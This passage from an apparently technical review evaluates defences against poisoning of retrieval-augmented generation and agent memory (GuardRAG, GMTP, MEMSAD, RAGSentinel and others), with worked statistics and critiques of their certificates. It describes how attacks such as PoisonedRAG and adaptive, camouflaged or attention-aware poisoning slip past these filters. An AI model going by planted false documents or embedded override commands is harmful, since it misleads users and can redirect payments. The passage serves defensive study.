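The theorem doesn't quite match the algorithm. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label, even if that label has less than half the votes. With five runs, the labels can split 2–2–1. If such ties go to the malicious answer, the attacker needs to contaminate only two runs, and the limit rises from 10.4% to 36.7%. With seven runs, three malicious labels win if the other four are split between two "correct" and two "neither". Sharma's limit for seven runs is 7.1%, but the probability of at least three contaminated runs is 24.4%. The theorem would apply if the system returned an answer only when its label had more than half the votes.

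The judge is a bigger problem because each question in the experiments came with a known correct answer and a known malicious one, and a deployed system has neither. If a judge could reliably recognise malicious answers, the system could discard them without a vote.

Random sampling can also leave out clean memories. If only one of the 20 memories contains the correct answer, it too appears in three or more of the five runs only 10.4% of the time. The certificate counts an uninformative answer as safe, so it doesn't limit how often the correct answer is lost. Clean accuracy fell from 90% to 85% in Sharma's test, but each draw in that test included half of the ten stored memories.

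*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares subsets of the retrieved texts before the model generates anything. By default it retrieves eight texts and forms all 56 subsets of three. If there are more than 200 subsets, it uses a random sample of 200. It represents each subset by joining its three embeddings end to end, then selects the subset at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the subsets. The language model receives a weighted average of that subset's embeddings in place of the texts.

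The method needs most of the subsets to be clean, which is stricter than needing most of the texts to be clean. With one poisoned text in eight, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean, but with two, only 20 are. Tan and colleagues describe their main test as 20% poisoning, but they round down to one poisoned text in eight. In a later test with 20 texts, also at 20%, four are poisoned and only 560 of the 1,140 subsets of three are clean, so the condition fails.

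The certificate limits the angle by which an attack can move the selected subset's joined embedding. Across the main tests, the average limit ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48° to 134°. Two embeddings 90° apart have a cosine similarity of zero, so the weaker limits allow the attack to replace the original content with something unrelated. Even a small angle wouldn't guarantee the same answer. Another limitation is that the theorem applies to the joined embedding, while the model reads the weighted average.

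Tan and colleagues say in their threat model that they don't assume a strict geometric separation between clean and poisoned texts. But in their appendix they assume that every subset with a poisoned text lies outside a ball containing most of the clean ones, which they call necessary for selecting a clean subset. The measured results are much better than the certificate implies, with attack success often around 1% and never above 9% in the main tests.

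### What each guarantee costs

The table compares the extra work and the effect on answers when there is no attack. The accuracy figures come from different models and questions, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Method | What the certificate limits | Answer and judge calls per query | Clean accuracy, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMSR, signatures only | Entries without a valid tag | 1 | 90%, 90% |
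| SMSR, both components | Probability of the attacker's answer | 10 | 90%, 85% |
| RobustRAG, keywords | Possible answers to a certified question | 11 | 69%, 71% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Probability of poison in the context | 11, plus up to 45 contradiction checks | 64%, 70% |
| PRA-RAG | Movement of an embedding | 1 | 61%, 60% |

Calls that read a single document are short, so response time rises less than the number of calls. Xiang and colleagues measured response times 1.16 to 3.65 times those of undefended RAG. With ten documents and Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG took 0.61 seconds per query instead of 0.17. PRA-RAG generates only one answer but took about six seconds with the same model, and comparing all subsets of 16 texts increased this to more than a minute.

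Clean accuracy also depends on how researchers score the answers. Xiang and colleagues checked whether each response contained the correct answer as a string and found that RobustRAG slightly improved accuracy on RealtimeQA. On the same questions, Shen and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge and measured 56% accuracy with RobustRAG and 64% without a defence. They also used a different version of Mistral-7B and reordered the documents, so the scoring may not explain the whole difference.

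Voting can protect an answer even when a false document looks just like a true one, because it doesn't require identifying the poisoned document. But the document stays in the store, and the system has to vote again for every query. Flagging a poisoned document before storage would protect all later queries, although a false alarm would make a clean document unavailable to all of them.

Poisoned entries can accumulate in a growing memory if nobody removes them. If three attackers each add one signed entry about the same subject and the retriever returns all three, SMSR's limit for that subject rises from 10.4% to 68.4%. A detector that found and deleted two of the three entries would bring the limit back to 10.4%.

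## How detectors without guarantees work

Most detectors that could find and delete poisoned documents have no proven guarantees. They rely on traces that known attacks leave in the text, in the similarities among retrieved documents, or inside a model that processes those documents. How well such a detector works against a new attack depends on whether that attack leaves the same traces.

### Perplexity and vector length

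An early check used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th of n tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. The check suits attacks such as HotFlip, which swaps tokens one at a time to bring a document closer to the query and often leaves strings of unrelated words. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* tested a limit of 200. This removed at least 99.6% of the retrieved documents from two HotFlip-based attacks, the white-box version of PoisonedRAG and Phantom, whose documents surface when a query contains a trigger word. Against the fluent texts of Adversarial Decoding, the same limit removed between 2% and 87%, depending on the retriever and dataset.

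Another early check removes documents with unusually long embeddings. Dot-product retrieval favours long vectors, so optimising a document's score can lengthen its embedding. With the retriever Contriever, this check removed at least 95% of the poisoned documents in every test. With DPR, which encodes queries and documents separately, it never removed more than 13.4%. In some tests it increased the number of poisoned documents, because the system replaces each removed document with another, which may also be poisoned. On Natural Questions, Phantom's documents appeared 145 times without the check and about 149 times with it. Cosine similarity ignores length, so an attack on a cosine retriever need not lengthen the embeddings of its documents.

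### Tokens that drive similarity

GMTP (gradient-based masked token probability) examines only the tokens that contribute most to a document's similarity to the query:

1. It measures how strongly the similarity reacts to a small change in each token's input vector, and selects up to ten tokens with above-average values.
2. It hides each selected token in turn and uses BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, to estimate the original token's probability.
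3. It averages the five lowest probabilities.
4. It removes the document if this average is less than a tenth of the typical value for 1,000 relevant documents.

On Natural Questions with DPR, the typical GMTP score was 0.225, so the threshold was 0.0225. White-box PoisonedRAG texts averaged about 0.0002, compared with 0.18 for clean documents. GMTP removed at least 96.7% of the retrieved poisoned documents in every combination of two retrievers, three datasets and three attacks, including Adversarial Decoding. Its false positive rate was about 5% or less.

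That average can hide a larger loss of useful documents. On MS MARCO with DPR, GMTP lowered a standard ranking score from 0.171 to 0.114 when there was no attack. Relevant documents often match a query through a rare name, and BERT gives rare names low probabilities too.

GMTP needs the attack to leave optimised tokens. In one test, the attacker optimised fewer tokens in each of 1,000 poisoned documents written for 200 Natural Questions queries. The last column multiplies the number retrieved by the share that GMTP missed:

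| Optimised tokens | Poisoned documents in the top ten | Share GMTP removed | Poisoned documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 282 | 50.4% | 140 |
| 5 | 571 | 96.3% | 21 |
| 10 | 678 | 99.9% | 1 |
| 30 | 773 | 100% | 0 |

Heavier optimisation gets more poisoned documents retrieved, but the filter removes almost all of them. The least optimised attack therefore leaves the most poisoned text in the context. The forged sentence "Tim Cook has led OpenAI since 2024" contains no optimised tokens, and the paper lists naturally written falsehoods among the attacks it did not test.

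*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025) proposes FilterRAG, which uses a text signal that doesn't depend on odd wording. A small language model first answers the query from each document separately. FilterRAG then counts how often words from the query and that answer occur in the document, and divides the count by the number of different words in the document. By default, it removes documents that score 0.2 or more.

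If only exact matches count, the Cook sentence shares "Tim", "Cook" and "OpenAI" with the query and its own answer, so it scores 3/7, or 0.43. The true sentence "Sam Altman has led OpenAI since 2019" also scores 3/7, and the filter removes both. The signal depends on poisoned texts being short and direct while clean ones are longer passages that mention the answer in passing.

### Documents that sit close together

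The five documents of a standard PoisonedRAG attack give the same false answer, so they tend to resemble each other. *GuardRAG* measured this for three attacks on 100 queries from each of three datasets. In 896 of the 900 cases, the average distance between poisoned documents was smaller than the average distance from poisoned to clean ones. The typical distance between two poisoned documents ranged from 0.22 to 0.52, compared with 0.65 to 0.68 between two clean ones.

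The filter built on this finding retrieves ten documents instead of five and drops near-duplicates. It then finds each document's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and places a threshold in the middle of the largest gap. Using that threshold, it repeatedly merges the closest groups of documents into clusters. Each cluster of at least three documents gets the score

S = cos(q, μ) · log(n + 1) / σ,

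where q is the query's embedding, μ the cluster's centre, n its size and σ the average distance of its documents from the centre. The filter removes the cluster with the highest score.

In one example, the query is what title a football statistics body gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Five poisoned documents contain the answer "World's Best Defender" instead of "World's Best Goalkeeper". Their nearest-neighbour distances range from 0.32 to 0.36, while those of the other five documents range from 0.61 to 0.95. The threshold is 0.486, the poisoned documents form one cluster, and the filter removes only those five.

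RAGSentinel keeps the documents that agree most, whereas GuardRAG removes the tightest relevant group. GuardRAG can therefore work when half of the retrieved documents are poisoned. In its main tests, which used that proportion, it removed 87–100% of the poisoned documents. But a cluster must contain at least three documents, so GuardRAG could remove a single poisoned document only together with at least two clean ones.

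Clean documents can also agree closely with one another. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages to an unpoisoned set, the filter removed 35.6% of the clean documents and accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, extra correct texts weakened poisoning, but such texts could form the kind of cluster that GuardRAG removes.

A second example shows how the usual scores can fail to reflect this loss. For a question about which county contains Macungie, Pennsylvania, the threshold was 0.697, just under the permitted maximum of 0.702. Five poisoned and four correct documents were in one cluster, and the filter removed all nine, leaving only an apartment listing. The language model still answered correctly, presumably from its own knowledge, so the case counts as a success for both accuracy and attack prevention.

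*GuardRAG* also reports two adaptive attacks. In the first, the attacker split five poisoned documents into groups of three and two, and the filter still removed 99% of them. The filter removes only one cluster per query, so the five documents must nearly always have ended up in the same cluster, and the test shows little about groups that form separate clusters. In the second, the attacker generated 15 candidates and used feedback from the defence to choose five that were less concentrated. The filter then removed 72% of the poisoned documents, and the attacker's answer appeared for 23% of queries, compared with 77% without a defence.

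### Estimating how many documents are poisoned

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, also treat close agreement as suspicious, but their RAGDefender first estimates the number of poisoned passages. For questions that one passage can answer, it divides the retrieved passages into two clusters and finds the five most distinctive words among them. If more than half of the passages contain most of these words, the estimate is the size of the larger cluster; otherwise, it is the size of the smaller one. RAGDefender then finds the most similar pairs of passages and removes the estimated number of passages, starting with those that feature most strongly in these pairs.

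RAGDefender reduced the share of answers containing the attacker's target from 89% to 2% on Natural Questions, with Gemini as the language model and four poisoned passages for every clean one. RobustRAG reduced it only to 69%, as expected, because it relies on a vote among passages and most of them were poisoned. On MS MARCO, with two poisoned passages for every clean one, RAGDefender reduced attack success from 97% to 15% when the attacker made the poisoned passages less similar to each other. Attacks that used synonyms, paraphrases or a mixture of methods succeeded 8–13% of the time against RAGDefender.

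The test sets favour this approach. Each Natural Questions set had one passage with the correct answer and four loosely related ones, so the clean passages were unlikely to cluster. For these questions, both clusters contain at least one passage, so the estimate can't be zero and RAGDefender always removes at least one passage, even from a clean set.

Results also varied with the RAG system around the filter. With six poisoned passages per clean one, Kim and colleagues found that the filter reduced average attack success from 64% to 13% in one system, but from 90% to 62% in another.

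### Signals inside a model

Some detectors check a language model's internal computations for signs of poisoning. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) poison a RAG system, record the language model's activations (its internal numerical values) as it generates the attacker's answers, and train a classifier to recognise similar activations. The classifier can detect a poisoned answer but doesn't identify which document caused it. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which providers of closed models usually don't offer.

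D-SCAN, from Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, uses attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes as a model generates each token. It adds up the attention that a document's tokens receive and divides by the document's length. After scaling these values to shares w₁, …, w_k that add up to 1, it computes their entropy:

H = −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ.

The entropy of five documents' shares is 1.61 if the shares are equal and 1.23 if one document has 60% and the others have 10% each. Ren and colleagues found lower entropy when documents were poisoned, and D-SCAN combines this measure with others in a linear classifier. They also found that poisoned answers had higher token probabilities than clean ones, so looking for uncertain answers would not reveal the attack.

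Their tests replaced two of five clean documents with PoisonedRAG texts. D-SCAN had an AUROC of 0.93, 0.83 and 0.91 on three datasets when it used ten generated answers per question, while their run of *RevPRAG* had 0.75, 0.71 and 0.74. With a single answer, D-SCAN's AUROC fell to 0.87, 0.80 and 0.88. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model used as a detector without special training, scored slightly lower, at 0.85, 0.79 and 0.85.

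These values don't establish how many attacks D-SCAN would catch at a low false positive rate. Under the equal-spread Gaussian model from the calibration analysis, the ten-answer results imply that it would catch about 42%, 17% and 32% of poisoned cases at a 1% false positive rate.

All three datasets contain questions that require several documents, so attention is more spread out when no document is poisoned. If only one of five documents answers a question, a model working correctly may also give that document 60% of the attention. The entropy is then the same 1.23 whether the document is true or false.

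A cross-encoder reads a query and a document together, and many RAG systems already use one to reorder retrieved documents. Its activations can help detect poisoned documents without access to the answering model. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, a detector trained on these activations with multi-instance learning, which treats several documents as one training example. CEG-RAG first decides whether the retrieved set contains poison, then identifies and replaces the riskiest passages. It detected more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of poisoned passages, at very low false positive rates, and reduced attack success by an average of 88.74%. The tests covered three datasets but only one poisoning attack.

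All three classifiers learn from examples of poisoning, so their measured performance holds for new attacks only if those attacks resemble the examples. The same condition applies to a calibrated limit on misses.

### A game between attacker and defender

Choudhary and colleagues argue that poisoning should leave a trace, because if one poisoned passage among ten changes the answer, it must have had more influence than the other nine. An attacker who uses few documents would then have to choose between an effective attack and one that is hard to detect.

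They express stealth as a game:

1. An arbiter picks a query and retrieves a clean set of passages.
2. The attacker adds poisoned passages, up to an agreed share of the set, and the arbiter retrieves again.
3. The defender receives both sets in random order and has to identify the corrupted one.

A defender who guesses at random wins half the time, so the defender's advantage is the distance between its probability of winning and ½. An attack is τ-stealthy if no efficient defender has an advantage above τ, and perfectly stealthy if τ = 0.

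Choudhary and colleagues' own defender computes each passage's share of the attention and chooses the set in which these shares vary more. It chose correctly 78% of the time on average, an advantage of 0.28. The average includes only attacks that succeeded against an undefended system, which should leave the strongest traces.

The game is also easier than real detection, where the defender sees only one set. Suppose the variance rises from 10 to 20 when an attacker poisons the results for one query, and from 30 to 40 for another. The defender wins both games by choosing the set with the higher variance. But in real detection, any threshold low enough to flag the poisoned set at 20 would also flag the clean set at 30.

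### What controlling an answer assumes

The argument is strongest when the clean passages agree. If nine passages support "Altman" and one supports "Cook", a model that answers "Cook" has followed the one passage over the other nine. The defender can identify the corrupted set because the model's answer conflicts with most of the passages in it.

Now suppose one clean passage supports "Altman", one poisoned passage supports "Cook" and the other eight are irrelevant. The poisoned passage has to outweigh only the Altman passage, and it may get no more attention than the Altman passage would have received without the attack. If no clean passage answers the question, the poisoned one can determine the answer by itself. It's normal for a model to rely on the only passage with an answer, so strong influence isn't evidence of poison in this case.

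Choudhary and colleagues therefore assume that the clean passages agree on the correct answer and that at least two of them support it. They also assume that fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, that the defender can read attention weights, and that the attack aims at a particular answer. In practice, retrieved passages often show little agreement. On RealtimeQA, an average of only two or three of ten retrieved documents contained the correct answer word for word, so a single poisoned passage among ten would compete with far fewer than nine that support the correct answer.

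### The attention filter

The Attention-Variance Filter looks for poisoned passages by measuring how unevenly attention is spread across the passages in a single retrieved set. It adds up the attention from the generated answer to each passage, in some versions counting only the passage's five or ten most attended tokens, then converts the totals to percentages and calculates their variance. If the variance is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the highest percentage and repeats the calculation. It stops when the variance is no longer above 26.2 or when it has removed the maximum share of passages that the defender thinks could be poisoned.

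If the Cook passage gets 28% of the attention and nine others get 8% each, the variance is

(18² + 9 × 2²)/10 = 36,

so the filter removes the Cook passage. The other nine then have equal shares, the variance is zero, and the filter stops. It would do exactly the same if the passage with 28% were the only one that contained the true answer.

The variance rule becomes less sensitive when several poisoned passages share the attention. Suppose m of ten passages each get x percentage points more than an equal share of 10%, and the rest divide the remainder equally. The variance is then x²m/(10 − m), and setting it to 26.2 gives the largest shares that pass:

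| Passages with extra attention | Share each can hold | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 18% | 53% |
| 4 | 16% | 65% |

Four poisoned passages out of ten could therefore receive almost two thirds of the attention without triggering the filter. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests with that proportion, the PoisonedRAG attack still succeeded about 33% of the time.

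When one passage in ten was poisoned, the filter's results depended on the language model. For prompt injection on RealtimeQA, the filter reduced the share of answers containing the attacker's target from 88.2% to 1.6% with Llama 2. With a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share fell from 49.6% to between 10.3% and 25.6%, depending on how many tokens the filter counted. For closed models such as GPT-4o, the defender can use the attention weights of a separate open model instead.

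The threshold of 26.2 is the mean variance of clean sets plus one standard deviation, so about 16% of clean sets would exceed it if the variances were normally distributed. Choudhary and colleagues accept these false alarms because losing one clean passage rarely changes an answer when other passages support it. This reasoning relies on the same assumption that clean evidence is redundant.

### Does a trace make detection practical?

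Choudhary and colleagues also built adaptive attacks that optimise a passage both to produce the false answer and to keep the attention variance low. These attacks needed full access to the model and the other passages, and took up to 10,000 seconds per query. On up to 35% of queries, a single poisoned passage got past the filter and controlled the answer. An influential passage therefore doesn't have to stand out on this measure of attention, which Choudhary and colleagues describe as a proxy for influence, not a causal measurement.

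Some other measure might still reveal the attack, but a defender might not be able to compute it. In cryptography, for example, a pseudorandom generator can expand a 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. An observer with unlimited computing power could try all 2²⁵⁶ keys and recognise the output, but there is no known practical way to tell a well-designed generator's output from random bits. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether poisoning attacks can hide their influence in a similar way.

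The influence of a single passage is fairly easy to measure without using attention. A defender can remove each of ten passages in turn and generate a new answer each time. If removing the Cook passage changes the answer from "Cook" to "Altman", that passage was decisive. This test fails if there are two copies of the poisoned passage and either is enough to produce the wrong answer, because removing one leaves the other. It also identifies a true passage as decisive if no other passage has the answer.

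The harder problem is therefore to distinguish harmful influence from useful influence. An observer who already knows who OpenAI's chief executive is can do this, but the system retrieved documents to find that out. In the earlier example of the supplier's bank details, an accountant could identify the false entry by checking the original invoice, which a detector that sees only the two entries can't do.

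### What a measured detection rate supports

GMTP's 100% filtering rate for Phantom on Natural Questions comes from 145 retrievals of only five poisoned documents, all written for the trigger word "iPhone". Counting each document once gives a sample of five, so the true detection rate could again be as low as 48%. The PoisonedRAG result is stronger evidence because it covers 1,000 poisoned documents and 200 questions, although one method produced all the documents.

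GuardRAG's result of 896 out of 900 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 98.9% to 99.9% if the cases were independent. They aren't fully independent, since each of the 300 questions appears under three attacks. All four exceptions came from one attack on one dataset, which suggests that the type of attack matters more than this narrow interval implies. The adaptive attention attack was tested on only 20 queries per dataset, so its 35% success rate represents seven successes and has an interval of about 15% to 59%.

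Such intervals estimate what would probably happen with more questions from the same datasets under the same attacks. They don't cover an attacker who switches methods after learning which detector is in use. *GuardRAG* reports that its defence removed 99–100% of the poison on HotpotQA under the three standard attacks and 72% under an attack that used feedback from the defence. These figures help predict how much poison it would remove if the same attacks were used again, but they don't guarantee a minimum for a new attack.

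## Guaranteed and empirical detectors compared

Detection rates from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own attacks, documents and thresholds. A fair comparison needs to test several detectors on the same poisoned documents, as Gowda did for MEMSAD and Quan and colleagues did for RAGSentinel. In both sets of tests, the certified method did best against some attacks, while methods without a guarantee did as well or better against others.

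### Four scores in one memory store

Gowda compared MEMSAD with three general-purpose outlier scores on 1,000 synthetic memory entries, using the MiniLM-L6 encoder. The energy score uses the same query history as MEMSAD. The other two don't use queries and measure how far a new entry is from known clean entries. Mahalanobis distance is measured from the centre of the clean entries and accounts for their spread in each direction, while the nearest-neighbour score uses the ten closest entries. For AgentPoison, the query history contained the attack's trigger, which favours MEMSAD and the energy score.

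| Score | AUROC, AgentPoison | AUROC, MINJA | AUROC, InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMSAD | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.816 |
| Energy | 0.945 | 0.969 | 0.698 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.533 | 0.786 | 0.534 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.420 | 0.694 | 0.452 |

The two scores that use queries clearly beat the two that don't, but it is less certain which of the leading two is better. The detection rates match those from Gowda's test with five poisoned entries per attack, a sample so small that an AUROC of 0.914 has a standard error of about 0.09. The energy score's lead on MINJA and MEMSAD's lead on InjecMEM could therefore both be due to chance.

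The threshold also matters. The energy score had a higher AUROC than MEMSAD on MINJA, but it caught only 20% of MINJA entries at its own threshold, while MEMSAD caught 80%.

The energy score is closely related to MEMSAD's. With the sign set so that higher means more suspicious, it is

T · log Σ exp(cos(E(c), E(qᵢ)) / T),

where the sum runs over the query history and T is a constant. When T is small, the result is close to the highest similarity. When T is large, it is close to the average similarity plus a constant. For the forged Cook entry, with similarities of 0.90, 0.45 and 0.60, T = 0.1 gives 0.906.

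The energy score is never lower than the highest similarity, so if the victim query is in the history, the energy detector is guaranteed to flag every entry whose similarity to that query exceeds the detector's threshold. The repaired lemma for MEMSAD's maximum-only score rests on the same argument. With 20 queries and T = 0.01, the energy score is at most 0.03 above the highest similarity, so the two guarantees are nearly the same. With T = 1, the threshold is higher than any cosine can be, so the guarantee covers nothing. The lack of a published certificate for the energy score therefore doesn't make it a different kind of detector.

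### Mahalanobis distance in two settings

Mahalanobis distance did badly in Gowda's store, but it was nearly perfect in an earlier study by Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*. For an embedding x, the squared distance is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the mean of the clean embeddings and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction. Suppose they have a spread of 0.20 in one direction and 0.05 in another. A new document 0.20 from the centre has a squared distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 16 if it lies in the second.

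Xian and colleagues tested 225 combinations of medical collections, encoders, question sets and planted texts. Each poisoned document consisted of a medical question followed by unrelated text, such as someone's contact details. The defender chose which questions to protect, collected clean documents for them, and flagged anything farther away than 95% of those documents. This method caught more than 98% of the poisoned documents with two of the encoders and more than 95% with Contriever. It also caught more than 95% of texts from the PoisonedRAG attack.

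The poison was easier to separate in this setting. The clean documents were passages from textbooks, clinical articles and abstracts, while every poisoned document began with an exam or research question. With Contriever, clean retrieved passages were about 70° from the questions (a cosine of 0.34), so a text that contains the question itself lies in an unusual direction. In Gowda's store, by contrast, a poisoned entry is another short note in a varied collection. An AUROC of 0.42 means that AgentPoison's entries usually looked more ordinary than clean ones.

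The number of clean examples probably matters too. MEMSAD's main tests used 50 reference entries, and MiniLM-L6 embeddings have 384 dimensions. Fifty points can vary in at most 49 directions, so the sample has no variation in the other 335. If the Mahalanobis test used the same 50 entries, they would all have the same squared distance from their centre within those 49 directions, 49²/50 = 48.0. Almost any new entry also differs from them in some other direction, where the distance calculation divides by a variance near zero, so it would look extremely distant whether or not it was poisoned. Gowda's results fit this explanation, since the detector flagged every poisoned entry and 96.4% of clean ones.

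Xian and colleagues reduced this problem with shrinkage, which blends the measured covariance with an equal variance in every direction. At a blend of 10%, the squared distance of 16 in the example falls to 9.1. But they set their threshold from the same documents they used to estimate the covariance, and those documents look closer to the centre than new ones. With 1,000 Gaussian embeddings in 768 dimensions and no shrinkage, a new clean document would have more than four times the average squared distance of the documents in the sample.

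The plots show clean and poisoned documents well apart, but the paper reports no false positive rate for clean documents outside the reference collection. Detection was highest with the least shrinkage, the setting in which new clean documents are also most likely to look distant. The 98% figure is therefore good evidence that the detector finds this kind of poison, but weak evidence that it avoids flagging clean documents.

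### Asking a language model

Gowda also asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify each new entry as a legitimate memory or an attack, without giving it any examples. For each of the three attacks, it classified 20 poisoned and 50 clean entries without error. Based on 95% confidence intervals, its true detection rate for each attack could still be as low as 83% and its false positive rate as high as 7%.

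The check took about 1.2 seconds per entry, compared with roughly a millisecond for MEMSAD. At those speeds, checking a personal store of 1,000 entries would take 20 minutes instead of one second, and checking a million documents one at a time would take two weeks instead of about a quarter of an hour.

Gowda attributes the perfect score to the wording of the poisoned entries, which contained explicit commands, such as an instruction to override all safety checks. Any detector that reads the text can spot these. The forged sentence "Tim Cook has led OpenAI since 2024" contains no command, so GPT-4o-mini would have to know who runs the company to reject it. It would have no basis for judging the supplier's bank details.

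Gowda expects MEMSAD to keep working if an attacker rewrites the commands in innocent-sounding language, as long as the embedding stays unusual. But the paper does not test GPT-4o-mini on such entries, and in its synonym tests MEMSAD missed most of the reworded entries under ordinary calibration. MEMSAD's advantage on such entries is therefore unproven.

The paper recommends using MEMSAD first and sending only borderline entries to the language model. How well this works depends on the threshold for "borderline". With a threshold one spread above the mean, as in the 200-entry test, sending only flagged entries to GPT-4o-mini would avoid about 90% of the calls, but one in five InjecMEM entries would enter the store without being checked by the model.

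### The composite defence's 100%

MEMSAD's abstract reports that composite defences caught every poisoned entry with no false alarms. The composite combines MEMSAD with a watermark check and a detector that compares each entry with 16 fixed probe questions. Gowda measured these separately in the main 1,000-entry test, along with a set of hand-written pattern rules:

| Detector | AgentPoison caught | MINJA caught | InjecMEM caught | False positive rate |
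|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Pattern rules | 60% | 40% | 80% | 10% |
| Probe questions | 100% | 7% | 60% | 1% |
| MEMSAD, ordinary queries | 0% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Composite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The probe questions are simpler than MEMSAD and have no certificate, but they caught far more entries from two of the three attacks. MEMSAD did better on MINJA and raised no false alarms.

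According to the appendix, the composite rejects an entry if the watermark check, MEMSAD or the probe questions flag it. The appendix also says that MINJA gets past the watermark because the agent itself stores the entry, and it attributes the 100% detection of MINJA to MEMSAD. But MEMSAD caught 40% of these entries and the probe questions caught 7%, so together they would catch at most 47%, even if they never caught the same entry.

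The composite reaches 100% only if the watermark check works against MINJA, as it did in the simulation. In that case the watermark check alone produces the result, which doesn't apply to an agent that marks everything it writes. The main text describes a different composite, a weighted sum of the watermark, rules and probe questions, but the appendix withdraws it. That version wouldn't explain the result either. An entry must score above 0.50 to be flagged, and a watermark alert alone scores exactly 0.50, so the entry also needs an alert from the rules or the probe questions. Those two caught at most 40% + 7% = 47% of MINJA entries.

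The false positive rate has a similar problem. As with MEMSAD+, it can't be lower than the rate of any single part, and the probe questions alone flagged 1% of clean entries. Elsewhere in the appendix, Gowda allows for a combined rate of up to 4%. The 7% is also odd, because MINJA has ten entries and no whole number of them makes 7%.

The difference between 47% and 100% detection matters more as an agent answers more queries. If each query independently retrieves poison with probability r, the chance of at least one retrieval in n queries is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At MINJA's measured rate of 14%, this chance exceeds 90% after 16 queries. If removing about half of the poisoned entries halved the rate to 7%, the chance would exceed 90% after 32 queries, while a composite that really caught every poisoned entry would keep it at zero.

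### RAGSentinel beside other defences

Quan and colleagues compared whole systems, so their figures describe the systems' answers rather than the detectors' flags on documents. They used 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, retrieved ten documents per question with Contriever, and poisoned one of the ten. The language models Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B answered the questions.

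Of the other defences, only RobustRAG has a certificate. TrustRAG removes tight clusters of documents and resolves conflicts using the model's own knowledge. AstuteRAG also weighs documents against what the model already knows, and CrAM reduces the attention that the model gives to documents with low credibility. These are averages over the three datasets and three models for the PoisonedRAG attack:

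| Defence | Correct, no attack | Correct, under attack | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 50% | 43% |
| CrAM | 73% | 57% | 34% |
| TrustRAG | 74% | 73% | 16% |
| AstuteRAG | 75% | 69% | 16% |
| RobustRAG | 67% | 68% | 16% |
| RAGSentinel | 70% | 67% | 6% |

RAGSentinel was clearly the best at suppressing the attacker's answer, but TrustRAG and AstuteRAG gave more correct answers both with and without an attack. Under attack, about a quarter of RAGSentinel's responses were neither correct nor the attacker's answer. One likely reason is that the filter also discards useful documents. Without an attack, it lowered accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points for Llama but only 2 for Mistral.

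Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions and attackers target 100 of them. At the average rates above, RAGSentinel would give the attacker's answer about 10 fewer times than TrustRAG, but it would also give about 445 fewer correct answers. That may be worthwhile if the attacker's answer sends money to a false account, but not if the questions are ordinary trivia.

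RAGSentinel had lower attack success than every other method in 20 of the 27 combinations of dataset, model and attack. In the other seven, RobustRAG or AstuteRAG equalled or beat it. On MS MARCO with Mistral, RobustRAG gave the attacker's answer to 3% of questions under PoisonedRAG and the correct answer to 87%, compared with 5% and 77% for RAGSentinel. Against prompt injection on Natural Questions with the same model, AstuteRAG's figures were 3% and 69%, and RAGSentinel's were 5% and 63%. With 100 questions per dataset, gaps of one or two points in attack success are too small to rank the methods, but RobustRAG's ten-point lead in accuracy on MS MARCO is less likely to be due to chance.

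HotpotQA, whose questions often require two documents, accounts for much of RobustRAG's weaker average. With Mistral and no attack, RobustRAG answered 57% of HotpotQA questions correctly, while the undefended system answered 73%.

The adaptive tests changed these results little. They used three attacks, each aimed at a different step of RAGSentinel. Averaged over these attacks and the three datasets, the attacker's answer appeared for 8% of questions with RAGSentinel, 13% with AstuteRAG, 15% with RobustRAG, 16% with TrustRAG and 43% with CrAM. On MS MARCO, however, RobustRAG kept attack success at 3–4%, compared with 7–11% for RAGSentinel, and answered more questions correctly. This contradicts Quan and colleagues' statement that RAGSentinel performed best in every setting. The comparison is also uneven because the attackers tailored their texts only to RAGSentinel.

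With Mistral, the average attack success rate against RAGSentinel was 7% when two different attacks each contributed one document, compared with 12% for two PoisonedRAG documents. Documents from different attacks probably resemble each other less, so they support each other less when the filter compares neighbours. Against RobustRAG, the average rose from 15% with one PoisonedRAG document to 26% with two documents from different attacks, because each false answer adds a vote.

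RAGSentinel took about 1.0 second per query, compared with 3.1 for RobustRAG and 0.5 for the undefended system. It therefore doubles the response time, though Quan and colleagues call the extra time negligible.

### Which signals an attacker can remove

Most of these tests used poisoned documents that contain the victim query or closely resemble one another. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, tested poisoned documents with neither feature. These documents leave out the query, mix the false claim with accurate text on the same subject, and have embeddings that lie farther apart. The researchers added ten of them per query and averaged the results over 1,000 queries from each of three datasets.

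The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the attacker's answer on HotpotQA:

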